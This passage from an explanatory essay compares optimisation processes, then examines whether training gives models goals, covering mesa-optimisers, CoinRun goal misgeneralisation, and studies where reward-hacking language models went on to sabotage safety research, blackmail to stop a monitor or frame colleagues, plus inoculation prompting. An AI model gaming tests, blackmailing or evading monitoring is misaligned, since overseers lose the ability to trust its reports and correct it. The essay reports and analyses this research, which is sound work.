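This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of L(w + σe) over all e. This follows from the same identity that gives the policy gradient, though evolution strategies vary the weights, while policy-gradient methods vary the outputs.

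Smoothing allows training on scores that have no useful gradient. If the loss is 1 for negative w and 0 otherwise, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Smoothing with σ = 1 gives it a slope of about −0.24 at w = −1, so gradient descent moves w towards the region where the loss is 0. But smoothing can also hide good solutions. If a bell-shaped dip in the loss has a width of 0.1, smoothing with σ = 1 reduces its depth to a tenth. Claim 1 therefore applies to the smoothed loss, and only on average.

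The method also gets little information from each measurement. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, works backwards through the layers and finds all N partial derivatives for a few times the cost of computing the loss once. A pair of measurements at w + σe and w − σe reveals only the slope along e. With m such pairs, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is about (N + 1)/m times its squared length. If the curvature is the same in every direction, then even with the best learning rate a step lowers the loss on average by only

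1/(1 + (N + 1)/m)

of what an exact gradient step achieves. With a million weights and 1,000 pairs, this is 0.1%. Rejecting every mutation that raises the loss is no better: the best mutation size achieves about 0.4/N of a gradient step per measurement.

The method has worked for fine-tuning language models (further training of a model that already performs well), although these figures suggest that it should not. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi and colleagues tuned models with up to 66 billion weights using two loss measurements per step. Their method needs much less memory than backpropagation, which has to store intermediate results. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used 30 perturbations per step on models with up to 8 billion weights, and reported better results than GRPO on a number puzzle.

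Malladi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. If only a few directions are strongly curved, random movement in the others does little harm. The sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one then replaces N in the formula above. If this ratio is 100, a step with 30 pairs achieves about 23% of an exact gradient step, however many weights there are. This may hold for fine-tuning but not for training from random weights.

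### Is SGD a form of selection?

Biologists usually define selection in terms of a population whose members reproduce at different rates. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes a broader definition that requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states last longer than others.
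3. A state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it.

Arthur's example is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. At one random combination per second, producing a given phrase would take about 10²⁵ years on average. If each wheel instead stops once it shows the right letter, while the others keep spinning, his formula gives about 95 seconds.

Arthur counts SGD as another case. Mini-batches make the weights vary, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar. States far from the optimum change faster because their gradients are larger. One objection is that the gradient directs the variation in SGD, whereas mutations are random. He replies that allowing for biased variation does little harm, and compares SGD with selective breeding.

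The comparison with breeding is weak. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce but not which mutations arise, while SGD computes an update and applies it without testing alternatives. Full-batch gradient descent also lowers the loss but has no random variation, so it fails Arthur's first condition. Selection in his sense therefore can't be what makes the loss fall. Long-lasting states also don't always have a low loss. For example, a ReLU network whose neurons are all inactive may hardly change, however high its loss.

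The process that Whitelam and colleagues studied makes random changes and keeps or discards them according to the loss, so it is a much clearer case of selection without a population than SGD is. SGD follows a similar path on average, but it calculates each step from an estimate of the gradient.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, often strings of bits. In each generation it copies the fitter ones more often, combines parts of different strings, and flips some bits at random. In 1994 Günter Rudolph proved that the standard version does not converge to the global optimum, but that it does if it always keeps the best string found so far.

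Both results follow from the fact that mutation can turn any string into any other. The population therefore eventually finds the optimum, but mutation also eventually destroys every copy of it unless the algorithm stores one.

The guarantee implies almost nothing about speed. If each of 100 bits flips with probability 0.01, the chance of turning a string into one that differs in every bit is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The general bound on the average wait is then 10²⁰⁰ generations, although there are only about 10³⁰ possible strings. Claim 3 holds here, but claim 4 does not unless more is known about the problem.

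### Beliefs and markets

Bayesian updating changes the probabilities of competing hypotheses as data come in. If hypothesis i has probability qᵢ and gave the new observation a probability Lᵢ, its updated probability is

qᵢLᵢ/L̄,

where L̄ is the average of the Lᵢ, weighted by the current probabilities. Frank points out that this is the equation for one generation of selection, with Lᵢ as the fitness. As in selection, whatever has a share of zero stays at zero, which is why Harper calls the replicator equation "non-innovative".

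If one of the hypotheses is true, the logarithm of its probability never falls on average. Its expected rise is the relative entropy between the true distribution of the next observation and the current prediction, which is never negative. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the two hypotheses are 60% and 50%. The odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis grow by a factor of about e^0.02 per toss, reaching roughly 500 million to one after 1,000 typical tosses. But if the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 40% and 60%, neither is true, and the odds keep shifting between them without ever settling.

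Markets can work the same way. If traders can bet on every possible outcome (a complete market), all save at the same rate and have logarithmic utility, each divides their bets among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The price of a bet then equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth, so their shares of wealth follow Bayes' rule exactly. A trader who thinks the 60% coin is fair ends up with a share of wealth about equal to the posterior probability of the fair-coin hypothesis.

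Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a more general result in 2006. In a complete market with bounded total resources, traders' survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs drive out the others. A more patient trader with wrong beliefs can still outlast an accurate one. If the patient trader values next period at 98% of the present and the accurate one at 95%, the difference in saving outweighs the advantage of 0.02 per toss from accuracy. Blume and Easley also showed that selection for accuracy can fail in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Attitudes to risk can then affect survival, and a trader whose mistaken beliefs lead to more saving may outlast an accurate one.

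### Comparison of the processes

In the table, T is the number of steps and N is the number of weights. A "global guarantee" means a proof that the process reaches the best possible value of its objective, however long that takes.

| Process | Function it never worsens | Conditions | Known failure | Global guarantee | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | Training loss | A smoothness constant K and η below 2/K | Loss can rise at the edge of stability | Only in special cases, such as very wide networks | Smallest squared gradient falls like 1/T |
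| SGD | None at every step; the loss falls on average while the gradient outweighs the noise | Unbiased gradients, bounded noise, small η | Keeps fluctuating at a fixed η | Only in special cases | Squared gradient falls like 1/√T |
| Newton's method | None without safeguards | Positive curvature and a start near a minimum | Can approach a saddle or maximum | One step on a convex quadratic; none in general | Very fast near a minimum |
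| Adam | None in general with mini-batches | Shrinking η and β₂ large enough for the problem | Can rest away from the minimum or diverge | None in general | Bound falls like (log T)/√T, down to a floor |
| Mutation that rejects every rise in loss | Training loss | Same data for every comparison | Small mutations can get stuck for very long times | In the long run, if the weights stay bounded | About N times slower than gradient descent if curvature is equal in all directions |
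| Evolution strategies | None at every step; the smoothed loss falls on average while the gradient outweighs the noise | Small steps or many perturbations | Smoothing can hide narrow minima | None in general | Up to about N times slower than gradient descent |
| Natural selection with constant fitness | Mean fitness | Large population, offspring like their parents | Mean can fall if fitness depends on other types or genes recombine | The fittest type present takes over | Its odds against other types grow exponentially |
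| Selection near an evolutionarily stable mixture | Relative entropy to that mixture | The mixture contains all types | Some games have no such mixture, and populations may cycle | Local only, and mean fitness may be below its maximum | Depends on the game |
| Genetic algorithm that keeps the best string | Best fitness found | Mutation can produce any string | No convergence without the stored copy | Yes | General bound can be worse than trying every string |
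| Bayesian updating | Log-probability of the true hypothesis, on average | The true hypothesis starts above zero | May never settle if no hypothesis is true | Yes, if the data can tell the hypotheses apart | Odds grow exponentially |
| Market selection | Log wealth share of the accurate trader, on average | Complete market, equal patience, logarithmic value of money | Can fail in incomplete markets | Yes, under these conditions | Relative wealth grows exponentially |

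## Whether lowering a loss gives the model a goal

Gradient descent can lower a loss without producing a model that pursues a low loss. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, but the claim that a model pursues a low loss is about what it does once the weights are fixed, including in situations that never came up in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because its designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. On this definition, an image classifier can have a very low loss without pursuing any goal. On a looser definition based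 only on behaviour, a model pursues a goal if it acts competently towards it, even in unfamiliar situations.

### What the training data leave open

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. A reward for reaching a door and a reward for reaching something red would give the same number in every training situation. Training uses only those numbers, so with the same random draws it would produce the same weights under either reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent can't earn both rewards by reaching the same object. So no theorem can show that it will head for the doors without assuming something more about the model or the training procedure. Guarantees for new data from the same source don't help, since all the doors in those data are red too.

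The implicit bias of gradient descent can determine whether an agent goes to doors or to red objects when the training data don't distinguish the two. Suppose the agent gives each object the score w₁ × (door signal) + w₂ × (red signal) and walks to the object with the highest score. It is trained to give red doors a score of 1. If a red door has a door signal of 1 and a red signal of 2, gradient descent starting with both weights at zero ends at w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.4. The training loss is then zero, but a blue door scores 0.2 and a red object that isn't a door scores 0.8, so the agent walks to the red object.

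Some theorems about reinforcement learning do rule out such a mismatch, because they cover every situation. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. It converges to a policy that collects as much reward as possible from every state. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, observes that if a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, this procedure would eventually send the agent there. But he adds that a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action, so real agents don't explore enough for such theorems to apply.

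### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one that earned reward.

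During training the coin lay next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. Training on one reward had thus produced two different proxies for the coin in the same system, moving right in the agent's behaviour and being near the wall in the critic's estimates.

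An agent's success rate alone can hide the problem. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got it in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. However, the engineer has to know what to vary. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training reward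 made either choice correct.

These experiments show a mismatch in behaviour. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that the networks search through plans with an objective of their own, and the experiments do not show this.

### Would a model seek reward itself?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce a model that does search in this way, because searching can help with the task. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser. Its objective has to produce good results in training, but need not be the training objective. In the case they find most worrying, the model has learned what the training objective is and scores well on it only because doing so serves some other goal.

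Turner goes further and argues that reward is not naturally a goal. In the policy gradient, the average of R∇log π, the reward R only scales how strongly an update raises the probability of what the model just did, and the model need not represent R anywhere. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, Turner expects the updates to strengthen computations about rubbish and bins, since those led to the reward. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot is trained in a room with blue walls, selection for reward alone gives no more reason to expect a robot that seeks reward than one that seeks blue walls.

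The argument shows that reward-seeking does not follow automatically. Turner's further prediction, that reward will be at most a secondary motive, is less well supported. He limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not learn a model of the environment, and says he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. A pretrained language model may already have learned from its training text what rewards and graders are.

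Much also depends on whether training ever rewards anything other than doing the intended task. Suppose 10% of coding problems have faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. A model that always writes honest solutions can pass at most 90% of the problems, so training favours a model that does whatever passes the tests, which can pass them all. But a model with a habit of hard-coding answers whenever the tests look wrong can also pass them all, without any general aim of getting reward.

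Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay, gives a careful version of the case for reward-seeking. It considers three kinds of motivation that could all produce nearly the best possible behaviour in training:

- The model seeks reward, or something closely tied to being selected, such as being deployed.
- It has some other long-term goal and scores well in order to gain influence.
- It has a patchwork of narrower motives that together score well.

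All three do about equally well, so which one training produces depends on other properties. A single aim that applies in every context gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit, which favours the first two over the patchwork. The second also requires the model to work out that scoring well serves its real goal, and that extra reasoning may fade if it never affects behaviour in training. This favours the first, although Redwood Research calls the outcome "far from certain".

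The claim that one general aim is simpler than a patchwork of skills is weak. A model that aims to score well still has to know how to prove a theorem or fix a program, so it needs most of the skills in the patchwork anyway. How much simpler a general aim makes the model is an empirical question.

Even reward-seeking can mean different goals, such as seeking the return on the current action or seeking the reward for the whole episode. An action's return counts only the rewards that come after it. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action's return equals the reward for the whole episode, so models with these two goals behave the same way. They could behave differently if rewards came at several points.

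Redwood Research suggests looking for evidence of reward-seeking by offering a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training against the result could teach the model to distrust such offers instead of removing its motive to seek reward.

### Same reward, different lessons

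Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to reward hack in coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but did not misbehave elsewhere. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues used this method, which gives the paper its title, in supervised training, where the model imitates example answers. Their training prompts explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that works only on the given test cases, and this kept models from learning to do it unasked.

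Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the reinforcement learning result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They then tested the models for misaligned behaviour, such as using blackmail to stop a monitoring system or framing a human colleague to expand their own role. Over five runs, models that had learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Inoculated models, whose prompts described hacking as aligned behaviour, also learned to hack but scored close to models that never had.

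Both conditions used the same rule for awarding reward, so that rule alone did not determine how the models behaved elsewhere. One explanation is that updates without inoculation strengthen a general readiness to break rules, whereas cheating is consistent with following instructions when inoculation is used. However, the prompt is part of the model's input, so the two conditions did not use exactly the same training data.

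Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. So a model's stated opinion of a behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it. The experiment covered only one model and one set of tasks.

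Other replications are less clear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Reward hacking appeared consistently, but wider misalignment did not. In one run, a model framed its colleague in 65% of trials but showed misalignment only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time on the other three tests. According to Jose and Stastny, this team found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

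Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an objection by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can tie a behaviour to that prompt, so the behaviour may seem to vanish in tests partly because the prompt has changed. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found evidence of this in supervised training. Their inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when given prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

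Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result when they diluted bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt also asked for answers in the form of a Python string.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception or choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this to illustrate how an optimising process can produce optimisers with different objectives, though they call it only an "evocative analogy". Turner uses it as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces creatures that pursue it, since humans don't pursue genetic fitness.

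Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects using the analogy to predict that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead as human capabilities did. He argues that what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour and keeps the changes from one step to the next. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that part of this account is misleading about evolutionary history. For instance, if culture passes on learned behaviour, not all of it is lost with each generation.

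Pope's distinction also matters for goals, because genes influence what a person wants only indirectly, through a brain that goes on learning. The human case is therefore poor evidence of how often gradient descent will produce a mismatch between what is selected for and what is pursued. But one case of such a mismatch is enough for Turner's counterexample, however it came about. The CoinRun agents provide direct evidence, since their mismatch arose under gradient descent itself.

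The mathematics of selection supports one premise of the argument. In the Price equation, selection acts on an inherited trait through its covariance with fitness, whatever the reason they covary. Suppose people of one inherited type want children and people of another want only sex. While sex reliably leads to children, both types leave equally many offspring, so selection favours neither. If contraception then cuts the second type's average from 2.1 offspring to 1.5, the ratio of the first type to the second grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation. If the first type started as one person in a million, it would make up half the population after about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

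So the equation is consistent with selection producing creatures that pursue fitness, provided that such a type exists and leaves more offspring than its rivals. Reliable contraception has been widespread for only a few generations. Gradient descent can likewise favour a reward-seeking model if it earns more reward than the alternatives on some training examples and small changes to the weights lead towards it.
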